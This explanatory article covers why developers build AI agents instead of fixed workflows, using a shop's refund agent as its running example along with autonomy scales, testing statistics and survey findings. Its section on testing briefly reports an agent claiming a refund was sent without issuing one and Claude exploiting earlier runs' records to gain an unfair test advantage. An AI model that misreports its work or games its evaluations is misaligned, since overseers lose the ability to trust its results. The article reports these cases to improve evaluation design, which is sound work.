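# Why developers build AI agents, and the risks that come with the benefits

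## What is an AI agent, and what does its developer leave open?

An AI agent is a software system that works towards a goal that a person sets, choosing and carrying out the steps on its own. Most agents today are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that runs a chatbot. While a chatbot answers in text, an agent can also search the web, edit files, send messages or make payments, and it keeps going until it has finished or something stops it. In *Building effective agents*, a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang single out customer support and programming as two especially promising uses.

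The economic case for agents rests largely on two benefits that developers hope to gain. The first is less design work, because developers no longer have to foresee every situation and specify what the program should do. The second is flexibility, since one system can take on varied tasks, including ones nobody had in mind when building it.

Both benefits come from leaving decisions open, but a developer who has not predicted an action has not checked it either. *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), an essay from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, traces some of the most worrying safety risks to the very advantages that lead people to build agents, such as not having to work out beforehand everything the system might do. The essay bases this view on a comparison of the values that research papers and marketing material attach to agents, so it offers a well-argued hypothesis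 about where harm comes from but does not measure how often harm occurs or how bad it is.

### A model, some tools and a loop

People in the field have argued about the word "agent" for decades. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalls collecting 211 definitions from Twitter users, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. He settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." His optimism may have been premature, since Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard definition. They compared the wording of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which describes what a customer can expect. Anthropic describes systems in which the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's wording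 specifies which part of the program is in control, so it is more useful for working out what a developer has left open.

The loop is simple enough to describe in full. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between one call and the next, and it stops after a single answer. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, the model can express an intent to use a tool but can't carry it out. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a search, a file edit or a payment. The harness is the ordinary code around the model, and it does the carrying out. One run goes roughly like this:

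1. The harness sends the model a text containing the goal, a description of each tool and whatever it has on the situation so far.
2. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it.
3. The harness runs that function and adds the result to the text.
4. The model receives the longer text and either requests another tool or gives a final answer, which ends the run.

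Because the text grows with each round, it also serves as the agent's short-term memory. The harness usually has a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of rounds, and it may pause the run at certain points so that a person can look at it. Some engineers use "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" only for the code that runs the loop. The makers of products such as Claude Code, a programming agent, use "harness" for everything that isn't the model. This wider sense is convenient for discussing risk because it covers every place where a developer can put a limit.

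The agent's behavior becomes hard to predict at step 4, because each choice depends on what the previous tool returned, and the developer can't know that while writing the program. A missing file or an odd search result early on can completely change the rest of the run.

### The same task as a workflow and as an agent

The usual alternative to an agent is a workflow, a program that may call a language model but runs its steps in an order the developer has fixed in code. Anthropic treats the difference between workflows and agents as the main architectural distinction. Anthropic's guide gives sorting customer emails into general questions, refund requests and technical problems as an example of a workflow, and issuing a refund as an example of what a customer support agent might do.

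So take an online shop that receives refund requests by email. As a workflow, its program could run as follows:

1. A language model reads the email and extracts the order number.
2. The program looks up the order in the shop's database.
3. If the customer placed the order in the last 30 days, the program pays back the full price and sends a standard confirmation.
4. If the order is older, the program sends a standard refusal.
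5. If the email contains no valid order number, the program forwards it to an employee.

The model does part of the work here and can make mistakes, such as misreading a digit. But it can't skip the date check or refund twice the price, because it doesn't perform those steps.

To build the agent, the developer instead writes a goal, such as "settle refund requests fairly and in line with shop policy", and connects four tools that let the agent look up an order, search the shop's policy documents, issue a refund and write to the customer. The harness runs the loop and hands the case to an employee if the agent hasn't closed it after twenty rounds.

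Now suppose a customer writes that one of the two lamps she ordered seven weeks ago arrived broken. The workflow refuses her a refund because seven weeks is more than 30 days. The agent might look up the order, find that the parcel only reached her last week, search the policy for damaged goods, ask her for a photograph and then refund one lamp. That would be sensible, even though nobody wrote a rule for late parcels with one broken item. But since no rule forbids it, the agent might equally well refund both lamps, or pay out based on her email alone.

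In moving from the workflow to the agent, the developer has stopped deciding:

- which tool to use first, and what follows it
- which facts matter, for instance the date of the order or the date of delivery
- how much evidence is enough before money leaves the account
- how much to pay back where the policy leaves room
- what the customer reads
- when the case is closed

The developer still writes the goal, chooses the tools and sets the limits in the harness. If the refund function itself rejects any amount above $100, the cap holds for a single payment whatever the model requests. (It doesn't stop the agent from making two payments of $90, unless the developer thought of that too.)

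Many real systems combine workflows and agents, as Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* points out. The shop could, for example, keep its five steps for ordinary requests and pass only the unusual ones to an agent. Even Anthropic's list of workflows includes a pattern in which a central model splits a task into parts that no developer defined beforehand, which makes it fairly close to an agent.

### Five levels of control

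Since the line is unclear, several researchers prefer a scale. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels, adapted from a post introducing smolagents, a programming library for building agents. The levels rank systems by how much the model's output affects the flow of the program. The last column of the table below applies the scale to the shop.

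| Level | What the model does | Who controls what | The refund program at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces text with no effect on program flow | The developer controls all functions and when they run | The model improves the wording of a reply |
| Router | Chooses between branches of the program | The developer controls what the functions do; the system controls when each one runs | The model sorts refund requests from other emails |
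| Tool call | Chooses a function and the values to pass to it | The developer controls which functions exist and when they run; the system controls how | At a fixed point, the model fills in the order number and the amount |
| Multi-step agent | Determines whether the program continues and what comes next | The developer controls which functions exist; the system controls which to use, when and how | The agent with its four tools |
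| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | The system | The model writes and runs its own function for paying out store credit |

According to Mitchell and colleagues, a higher level means less input from the user and less code from the developer, so design work falls as the level rises. They call flexibility, meaning the use of diverse tools and the exchange of data with many other systems, a fundamental motivation for building agents, and they expect it to grow with the level too. They also expect the risks to safety, security and privacy to rise at each step. These judgements come from a review of products and literature. They fit the refund example well enough, but they don't establish that the five rows are equal steps on a measured quantity.

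In the text of the paper, full autonomy, the highest level in the bottom row, means writing and executing code beyond predefined constraints, and the title opposes autonomy in this sense. Read literally, the row would include all programming agents, because they routinely write and run new code. But a programming agent that can only run its code inside a sealed test environment seems to fall somewhere between the last two rows. The earlier Hugging Face essay, which contains nearly the same table, leaves the developer a little more control at the highest level, where they still define the system's high-level functions.

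A scale of program flow also doesn't measure how much damage a system can do. A router whose "yes" branch pays out money automatically can do more damage than a multi-step agent that only searches policy documents, even though the agent is two levels higher on the scale.

### Four characteristics that add up to agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) offer a way to describe that difference in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, written before agents of the current kind were common. They deliberately named four characteristics rather than give a yes-or-no definition. The more of these a system has, particularly in combination, the more agency they ascribe to it.

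- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal from its operators or designers without a concrete specification of how to do so. The refund workflow has very little of it and the refund agent has a lot.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. It is high if the agent's refunds go straight to the customer's bank, and much lower if an employee releases each one.
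- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. An agent that works to keep the average time per case as short as possible would have more of it than one with a loose instruction to be fair.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers have designed or trained the system to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions over a long horizon. Asking for a photograph today in order to settle a payment next week is a modest case.

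Underspecification matters most for the question of what a developer leaves open. Chan and colleagues explain agency with the example of a literature review. Someone who uses a search engine types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up their bibliographies and writes down what is relevant. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the rest. The user no longer needs to specify which papers are relevant but, as Chan and colleagues note, may also be unable to, and so may lose control over the selection along with the work.

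Chan and colleagues also separate agency from error. They think designers can lack control over a system's behaviour even without bugs, which other scholars had named as the obvious exception to that control. If the refund agent pays for both lamps when only one was broken, every line of the harness may have worked exactly as its developer intended, because the developer had left that choice to the system.

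They borrow the underlying relationship from economics. In principal-agent theory, a person or organisation, the principal, delegates a task to an agent, who has different information and incentives and works without step-by-step instructions. Employers and their staff are the familiar case. Here the shop is the principal and the software is the agent. The comparison is meant to be limited, and Chan and colleagues stress that calling a system an agent moves no moral responsibility from people onto it.

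### Autonomy is not capability

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person choosing or approving each action, and capability is what the system could do. A developer can set the two separately, although newer models tend to arrive with more of both. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. It describes one agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools, computer and request (a study of the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and changes only the user's role. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. The next role is collaborator, followed by consultant, in which the user comments while the agent plans and carries out most of the research. The agent involves an approver only in some decisions, and an observer mostly watches. These are sketches, not experiments,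 but they establish that the levels are possible with a single system.

An agent can also have high autonomy while being able to do almost nothing. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which processes large volumes of sums in the background without supervision. Chan and colleagues give the similar example of factory robots, which run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them.

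Offices have long distinguished between what employees can do and what they are allowed to do. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), notes that an employee may be able to do a task alone and still need approval first. The paper rates each AI system twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do. The capability rating is the upper limit for the permitted level, which also depends on factors such as the possible damage and whether someone can undo the action. A change to a code repository is easy to reverse, while a command to a chemical plant may not be. The paper reports that ExxonMobil deliberately held one of its own agents, which does data engineering, below the level its capability would have allowed. Zheng, Dong and colleagues expect most applications to stay at levels where humans carry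 out or supervise the work.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify degrees of autonomy. Some researchers grade it by the length of the tasks a system can complete, from minutes to months of human work, but that looks much more like a test of capability. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) instead rates applications by inspecting their code. That seems more accurate, since much of an agent's autonomy comes from its harness. If two shops gave the same model the same tools and goal, but one shop's harness held every refund until an employee approved it, that shop's agent would have far less autonomy.

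## Why set a goal instead of writing out every step?

Writing out every step works well when there are few steps and few kinds of case. The refund workflow has only three possible results (pay, refuse or forward to an employee), and a programmer could probably finish it in a day. The work grows once the shop wants its program to judge requests as well as an experienced employee, who considers much more than the date of the order.

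### When the rules multiply

Suppose the employee considers ten questions, such as how late the parcel was, how bad the damage is and what proof the customer sent. If each question has three possible answers, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A developer who spent one minute deciding on each combination would need almost 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

This figure is for the worst case, though. If the answers are independent, ten separate rules cover every combination. The customer's language determines the language of the reply, her payment method determines where the money goes, and neither rule depends on the other. The developer needs many more rules only when answers interact. A missing photograph hardly matters for a $5 bulb, but it does for a $900 chandelier, unless the customer has bought from the shop for ten years without a complaint. The rule for photographs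 then has to include the price and the customer's history. The table shows how the number of cases grows with the number of answers that a developer has to consider together.

| How the ten answers affect the decision | Cases to decide in advance |
|---|---|
| Each answer matters by itself | 10 questions × 3 answers = 30 |
| Any two answers can matter together | 45 pairs × 9 combinations = 405 |
| Any three answers can matter together | 120 trios × 27 combinations = 3,240 |
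| All ten answers matter together | 59,049 |

Unforeseen cases are a separate problem. An eleventh question with three answers would triple the largest figure to 177,147, but a developer who hasn't thought of the question won't write any rules for it. The program can forward odd cases to an employee only if it recognises them as odd. The customer with the late parcel and the broken lamp had a valid order number and an order date, so the workflow treated her email as an ordinary late claim and refused it.

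Programming tasks have both problems. Anthropic notes that the number of files to change, and the change each one needs, probably depend on the task. Web research is similar, since any page can change what is worth looking for next. By contrast, sending invoices and converting currencies involve few surprises, and their rules rarely affect each other.

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig imagine an agent that looks up each action in a table, with one entry for every possible history of its perceptions. If there are P possible perceptions and the agent receives T of them in its lifetime, the table needs P + P² + … + Pᵀ entries. For chess, the table would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if the table were small enough to store, the designer would have no guidance on how to fill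 it in.

But a short program can replace a large table. Russell and Norvig point out that a five-line program has replaced the huge printed tables of square roots that engineers and schoolchildren once used. So a large number of cases doesn't by itself justify an agent, because a compact rule may cover them all. Nobody seems to have found such a rule for judging refunds fairly, and developers hope that a language model can do it without one.

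### Deciding with the facts of the moment

A programmer decides what to do about a refund months before the customer writes. An agent decides with her email, her order and her photograph already in its text. This argument from information is older than language models. For Russell and Norvig, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions, and it should learn what it can to make up for knowledge that is partial or wrong. (They use the word differently from the previous section. An agent that needs an employee's approval for every payment could still be autonomous in their sense.)

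Their examples of the opposite are insects. A dung beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away on the way there, the beetle continues to the nest and makes the same plugging movements without it. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to get the caterpillar. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of moves. Evolution built an assumption into each insect's behaviour, and the behaviour fails when that assumption is wrong. The refund workflow has the same weakness, because it assumes that parcels arrive soon after customers order them.

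Russell and Norvig don't recommend leaving everything to the agent, however. Without some initial knowledge from its designer, a new agent would have to act at random.

They also say that setting a goal saves work later, when circumstances change. Rules that tell a self-driving taxi where to turn only work for one destination, and a designer has to replace them all for another. A taxi that works from a goal only needs the new destination. In the refund example, extending the deadline from 30 to 60 days means changing one number in either design. But a new policy on sets with one broken item would probably need several new branches in the workflow, and perhaps only a new paragraph in the policy documents that the agent searches.

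In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Nicholas Jennings made the argument a principle of software engineering. In *Agent-Based Computing*, he complained that existing methods defined the interactions between a program's components too rigidly. In *On agent-based software engineering* (2000), he called it futile to try to predict all the possibilities at design time, and proposed that components decide on their interactions while the system runs.

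His main example is a factory that builds cars to each customer's specification. The standard approach was a central schedule, typically covering one day, that set which part went to which machine and when. Factories rarely kept to it because machines failed and operations took longer than planned. The controller then had to do the work of making a new schedule or treat the old one as a rough guide. Several companies replaced the schedule with agents. Each part had an agent whose goal was to get it through all its operations, and each machine had an agent whose goal was to process as many parts as possible and which chose the parts to accept. If a machine broke down, the agents for the waiting parts could negotiate with another machine's agent.

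Jennings credits agent-based systems with higher throughput and greater robustness, but he admits that no quantitative data compared agents with other ways of building software. He also notes that when components choose their own interactions, the pattern and outcome of those interactions become unpredictable. Designers can reduce this unpredictability with fixed protocols or preset structures, but these restrictions also limit the power of the approach.

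Designers in the 1990s still had to program how a part's agent should negotiate with a machine's agent. Language models have some general judgement, so today's developers can let the agent decide how to carry out each step as well as what order to take the steps in. The reasons for setting a goal have otherwise hardly changed. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a white paper for companies, likewise credits agents with adapting to feedback and intermediate results.

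This argument is easy to overstate, because a workflow also uses current facts. The refund workflow looks up the order date when the email arrives, but its programmer decided in advance which facts to look up and what to do about them. Deciding in advance also has advantages. A developer can ask a lawyer, go through a thousand old cases and test a rule before applying it to any customer, whereas an agent can use only what its model learned in training and what its text contains. If one group of fraudsters sends a hundred plausible claims under different names, an agent that handles each email separately may never detect the fraud. Deciding in the moment helps most when the important facts differ from case to case and the agent can get them with its tools.

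### Cheaper work and better solutions

Chan and colleagues give two economic reasons to expect more systems of this kind. First, a less agentic system by definition needs more human intervention, either to make decisions or to specify procedures, so a more agentic one might do the same task much more cheaply. Second, a system whose method isn't prescribed has more solutions to choose from, and some may be much more efficient than anything a person would have found. Chan and colleagues expect companies that use more agentic systems than their competitors to make more profit.

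The cost argument covers human work but not the cost of running the system. Anthropic warns that agentic systems are often slower and more expensive in exchange for better performance. The extra running cost recurs with every case, so it can eventually exceed the one-time saving in design. If, hypothetically, an agent saves the shop $20,000 in programming but costs 50 cents more per refund than the workflow, the saving is gone after 40,000 refunds. Other things being equal, this favours agents for varied tasks that each come up rarely, and fixed steps for a single task repeated many times.

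Chan and colleagues support the argument about quality with one piece of evidence, from the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of move 37, which seemed confusing at the time. Its developers hadn't told it to play there, and a program restricted to moves that experts would recommend might never have considered that move.

The example's logic is sound, because adding options can't make the best available option worse. But a person or program still has to find that option, and Go makes the search unusually easy. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, every game ends with a clear winner, and a program can play any number of practice games without harming anyone. A refund agent has none of these advantages. The shop may learn only months later, if ever, whether a generous refund kept a customer, and it has no score for how fair the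 refund was.

A larger space of solutions also contains more bad ones, and a surprising move looks much the same whether it is brilliant or a blunder. The result of the game settled the question for move 37, but if a refund agent does something equally surprising, there may be no result to judge it by.

Some practical tasks are closer to Go than refunds are, because success is easier to measure. Chan and colleagues mention that Google and its AI company DeepMind have used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward, to control cooling in data centres, where engineers can measure the energy used. Programming is fairly close too. According to Anthropic, agents can use automated tests to verify and correct their solutions, although people still need to review whether a solution suits the wider system. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that letting a system choose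 its own means can produce something better than experts expect, at least where success is easy to measure, but a single move can't show how often this happens.

### What the companies that sell agents advise

In its 2024 guide, Anthropic told developers to look for the simplest solution and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improved results. It said that a single call to a language model, with relevant documents and examples supplied, is enough for many applications. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where developers can't predict the number of steps or fix a path in code. It added that developers need some trust in the model's decisions to use an agent.

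OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, from 2025, concentrates on work that has resisted automation. It recommends agents for three kinds of task:

- decisions that need judgement or involve exceptions, with refund approval as the example
- systems whose rules have become so extensive that updating them is costly or error-prone, as in security reviews of suppliers
- work that depends heavily on unstructured material such as ordinary language and documents, as in a home insurance claim

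If a task clearly meets none of these criteria, OpenAI thinks a deterministic program, which always does the same thing with the same input, may be enough.

The rule about overgrown rulebooks matches the count of combinations rather well, since interacting conditions make a rulebook hard to maintain. The point about unstructured material is weaker, because OpenAI compares agents with traditional rule-based software, which can't read a letter, while a workflow with fixed steps can do so by calling a language model. Unstructured input is therefore a reason to use a language model, but an agent is justified only when the steps can't be predicted.

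By March 2026, the recommended starting point had changed. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises developers to try a single agent first, with the steps written into its instructions. If that works well enough, they shouldn't build a workflow. Otherwise, they should add structure where the agent falls short and compare the results with the single agent's to check whether the structure helps.

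The two pieces of advice are more consistent than they may look, because they use "workflow" in slightly different ways. In the 2026 guidance, a workflow is mostly an arrangement of several agents, each of which can choose its own actions within a step. Both also recommend starting with the simplest thing that works, but what counts as simple seems to have changed, since one capable model with tools and a list of instructions now takes less effort to set up than a chain of separate calls. Anthropic earns money when developers use its models, so its earlier advice to do without agents where possible went somewhat against its own interest, while the newer advice doesn't.

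### What happened when developers removed steps

Handwritten steps can also become unnecessary as models improve. On long programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its text approached the maximum length, so Anthropic's engineers had the harness clear the text from time to time and start a fresh agent with a handover note. When they ran the same harness with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the resets as "dead weight" from then on.

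An engineer at Anthropic gave a more detailed account in March 2026, describing a harness that built whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. It ran three agents. A planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through the result and reported faults. The generator had to build one feature at a time, in rounds called sprints, and agree with the evaluator before each sprint on what the finished feature should do.

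The harness was clearly useful with Opus 4.5. When the engineer requested a program for making retro video games, a single agent without the harness produced a game that didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game but cost more than twenty times as much.

The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. A radical cut performed worse than the original and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one component at a time. With the newer Opus 4.6, the sprints were unnecessary, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them on its next task, a music production program. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building immediately and produced fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator but moved its checks to the end of the run. It still found serious gaps. For instance, users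 couldn't move clips along the timeline, and the record button didn't record anything.

This is one engineer's judgement of a few runs, and the model and the task changed along with the harness. The account makes it plausible that Opus 4.6 no longer needed sprints, but it doesn't establish that removing them made the program better. It does give a useful reason for leaving steps open. The engineer kept the planner from specifying technical details because a mistake there would have carried over into everything the generator built on it. The engineer thought it wiser to specify what the agents had to deliver and let them work out how.

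Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports a large gain from letting the model, rather than the harness, decide what tool output to keep. The model writes code that calls the tools and filters the results, instead of receiving each tool's full output. This raised Opus 4.6's accuracy from 45.3% to 61.6% on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web. The figures are Anthropic's own and cover one model on one test.

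All these steps made up for something the model did badly, so they lose their value when the model improves. The shop's 30-day limit is different because it reflects what the shop has decided to offer. A stronger model might apply the limit more sensibly, but it wouldn't make it out of date.

### Where fixed steps remain better

By contrast, a language model proved too unreliable for a small task at the company Imprint. In *Building an internal agent*, the engineer Will Larson describes a chat channel where colleagues posted pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. People often forgot to mark the ones that had already been merged, or accepted into the code. Larson told a language model to fetch the last ten messages, extract the link from each, check its status, and add a "merged" symbol where appropriate. This nearly worked, but the model sometimes marked pull requests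 that hadn't been merged, and then nobody reviewed them. Colleagues couldn't rely on the symbol to decide what to review, so Larson's team added the option of running such tasks with ordinary code.

Larson's four instructions already described the whole procedure. The task had no interacting answers to weigh and few, if any, unforeseen cases, so giving it to a model saved almost no specification work and added a chance of error. Fixed steps are better for any task where someone can write down the complete procedure and a program can check each condition exactly. Anthropic similarly recommends checking code style with existing deterministic tools rather than a second model.

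The chance of error also grows with the number of choices. If a model gets each choice right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, about 18% of twenty-choice runs will contain at least one mistake. Agents do notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the real figure may be lower, but code that compares two dates doesn't have a 1% error rate. This difference in reliability matters most when a mistake is harmful or hard to spot, as a wrongly marked pull request was for Larson's colleagues.

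Consistency is another reason to use code. Two customers with identical claims should get identical refunds, and a fixed rule guarantees this, but a model judging each claim separately can't. Code is also faster and cheaper to run, especially for tasks that come up thousands of times a day.

Larson's team still starts every new task with a language model in control, and rewrites the task as code if the model proves too slow or unreliable. The rewriting takes little effort because Claude Code can almost always turn the instructions into a working script on the first try. Setting a goal therefore saves less design work than it used to when people already know the steps. It now saves the most on tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance.

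## Does the design work disappear, or does it move?

A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds no longer has to write a rule for parcels that arrive late with one broken lamp. But it has to do other work that the refund workflow hardly required, most of it before the agent answers its first customer.

### What the shop has to prepare

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes both the refund function and the line of code that calls it. An agent may call the function, call a different one or write back to the customer, and its choice depends heavily on how the developer has named and described each tool. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* (2025) recommends describing a tool as one would to a new colleague, including everything experienced staff take for granted. If the shop's refund tool asks for an "amount", the agent could enter the price of one lamp or of the whole order,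 in dollars or in cents. A clearer name prevents some of these mistakes. Anthropic also suggests merging related tools, so that one request returns a customer's details, recent purchases and notes.

Designing an agent's tools can take longer than writing its instructions. When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model made mistakes with file paths that depended on the current folder until the engineers changed the tool to require full paths.

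Instructions may start as a single paragraph, but they tend to grow. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that about half the agents in their survey had prompts under 500 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word), while 12% had prompts over 10,000. Their interviews suggest that long prompts build up as teams add exceptions, policies and safeguards. The refund agent's prompt might eventually say that the 30 days start on delivery, that chandelier refunds need a photograph and that regular customers don't need to send one. The developer hoped to avoid writing these rules, and contradictions between them are harder to find in plain English than in code.

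The shop also needs limits in the harness. A $100 cap works better on the total paid per order than on each payment. Pan and colleagues describe one team whose agent reports faults but can't change the live system, and another whose agent has the same access rights as the person using it.

To test all this safely, the developer needs a copy of the order database, a payment function that records refunds without moving money, and someone to play the customer when the agent asks for a photograph. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a second language model often plays this part. Each run should begin with a clean copy, because traces of earlier runs can distort the result. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from previous attempts.

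Then someone has to judge the results. Anthropic outlines a test for a refund agent. Ordinary code checks that the refund exists in the database, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that it paid no more than $100, while a language model grades whether the reply was sympathetic and clear. The database check matters because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" without issuing one.

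The checks can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. On another test, the same model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. A business might regard that as excellent service or a serious fault, and it has to decide which before it can grade the run.

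During testing, the developer has to make some of the decisions they had left open. If a shop's agent refunds a lamp based only on an email, the shop has to decide how much evidence a refund requires before it can mark the run right or wrong. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on every test case. Settling only the cases in the test is still less work than writing a complete rulebook.

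The cause of a failure is harder to find in an agent than in an ordinary program. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), there may be no single faulty statement to repair, because the cause can lie in the model, the harness, a tool or the way they interact. If the agent pays for both lamps, perhaps the order tool listed the pair as one item, or the policy was vague, or the model overlooked the word "one". The developer has to read the record of the run to find out which.

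*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that building such records into the live system helped the team behind Claude Research, Anthropic's research agent, locate failures and address their causes. The team also found that a software update could reach agents in the middle of their work. At the shop, a customer might send her photograph three days after the agent asked for it, and by then the developer may have replaced the tool that was supposed to receive it.

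### How many test runs are enough?

The refund workflow has so few paths that its developer can test them all, with an order that is 30 days old, one that is 31 days old, one without a valid number and so on. If the program refuses the 31-day-old order once, it will refuse it every time. (The exception is the model's reading of the order number.)

An agent may handle the same email differently from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent operating ordinary computer programs solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly four tasks in ten, then, a single attempt could have succeeded or failed. The agent ran on GPT-5, an older model, so current agents may be more consistent.

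Runs with the same result can still differ. Two runs might both refund a lamp even though only one looked at the photograph. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separately measures whether repeated runs succeed equally often, take similar steps and cost about the same.

Since the developer can't check every path, they have to estimate how often the agent fails. Suppose it fails in a proportion p of cases. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n runs do succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

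(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

| Runs without a single failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong decisions this still allows per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

If one run fails, the shop would need about 475 runs instead of 300 to show a failure rate below 1%.

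Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 test tasks because early changes to an agent usually have large effects, which a small test can detect. But an agent that fails almost 6% of the time could still get a perfect score on 50 tasks, so that score isn't enough to justify letting it pay refunds without further checks. If an employee needs five minutes to judge each run, judging 3,000 runs would take 250 hours, about a quarter of the time needed to decide all 59,049 combinations in the worst-case rulebook.

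The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and the test cases resemble real ones. If the shop runs one email 300 times, it learns only about that email. A random sample of 300 past emails is much better, although it won't include next year's frauds. The calculation also counts only the failures the graders notice.

Any estimate applies to one combination of model, harness, tools and surroundings, and seemingly minor technical details can affect it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a programming test, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Changing the model can matter more, and the developer may not be the one who changes it. Lyu and colleagues describe a "change nothing, change everything" effect, where a provider updates its model and the agent plans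 and uses tools differently, although the team hasn't changed its own code, prompts or tools.

If the shop switches models after 3,000 clean runs, those runs come from a system it no longer uses. They still have some value, since the new model may behave similarly on most requests, but the formula gives no way to calculate how much. The safe course is to repeat the tests. The same applies if the shop's customers change, for example because it starts selling abroad.

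The $100 cap is ordinary code, so a few exact tests, rather than 3,000 runs, can establish that it rejects $101. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* recommends measuring pass rates over many runs for the model's behaviour and using conventional software tests for the harness. Each limit that a developer moves from the prompt into code therefore leaves less to test statistically.

### What production teams report

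Pan and colleagues studied agents that already had real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and 6 with pilots, and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. All questions were optional, so some percentages are based on far fewer answers.

Most of these agents worked in short stretches. Of the 60 respondents to this question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers also set the main structure of the task in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but chooses its own actions within each stage. Only one team let its agent explore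 freely, in a sealed environment with strict checks on the results.

Many of these systems would count as workflows under Anthropic's definition, or at least as mixtures of workflows and agents. The study is therefore weaker evidence about highly autonomous agents, but it is informative about design work. Teams that needed dependable results generally went back to specifying the order of the main steps.

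People also did much of the testing. Among the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human checks, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined several methods. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on user feedback or on comparing versions in live use. In regulated fields, building such a set could take months of collecting and labelling data. Some feedback also came late, since the developers of an insurance agent might learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delayed approval.

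Eleven of 29 respondents ranked core technical performance as their hardest challenge, far more than chose any other category. This category includes reliability, speed and the ability to handle more users. Reliability also came up repeatedly in the interviews. Some teams found that a newer model broke an agent they had tuned to an older one, and kept the older model running alongside the new one.

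The sample over-represents the researchers' professional networks, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. A study of deployed agents also leaves out projects that were never deployed, which may have had worse difficulties. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry.

Between February and May 2026, Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations who build programming agents, and then surveyed 80 more. They concluded that bottlenecks "shift rather than disappear". As writing code took less effort, work on requirements, coordination and deployment became more visible, and reviewing generated code and evaluating the agent's behaviour became more central. Teams increasingly define tests early and use the results to guide development. They also test and version prompts alongside code.

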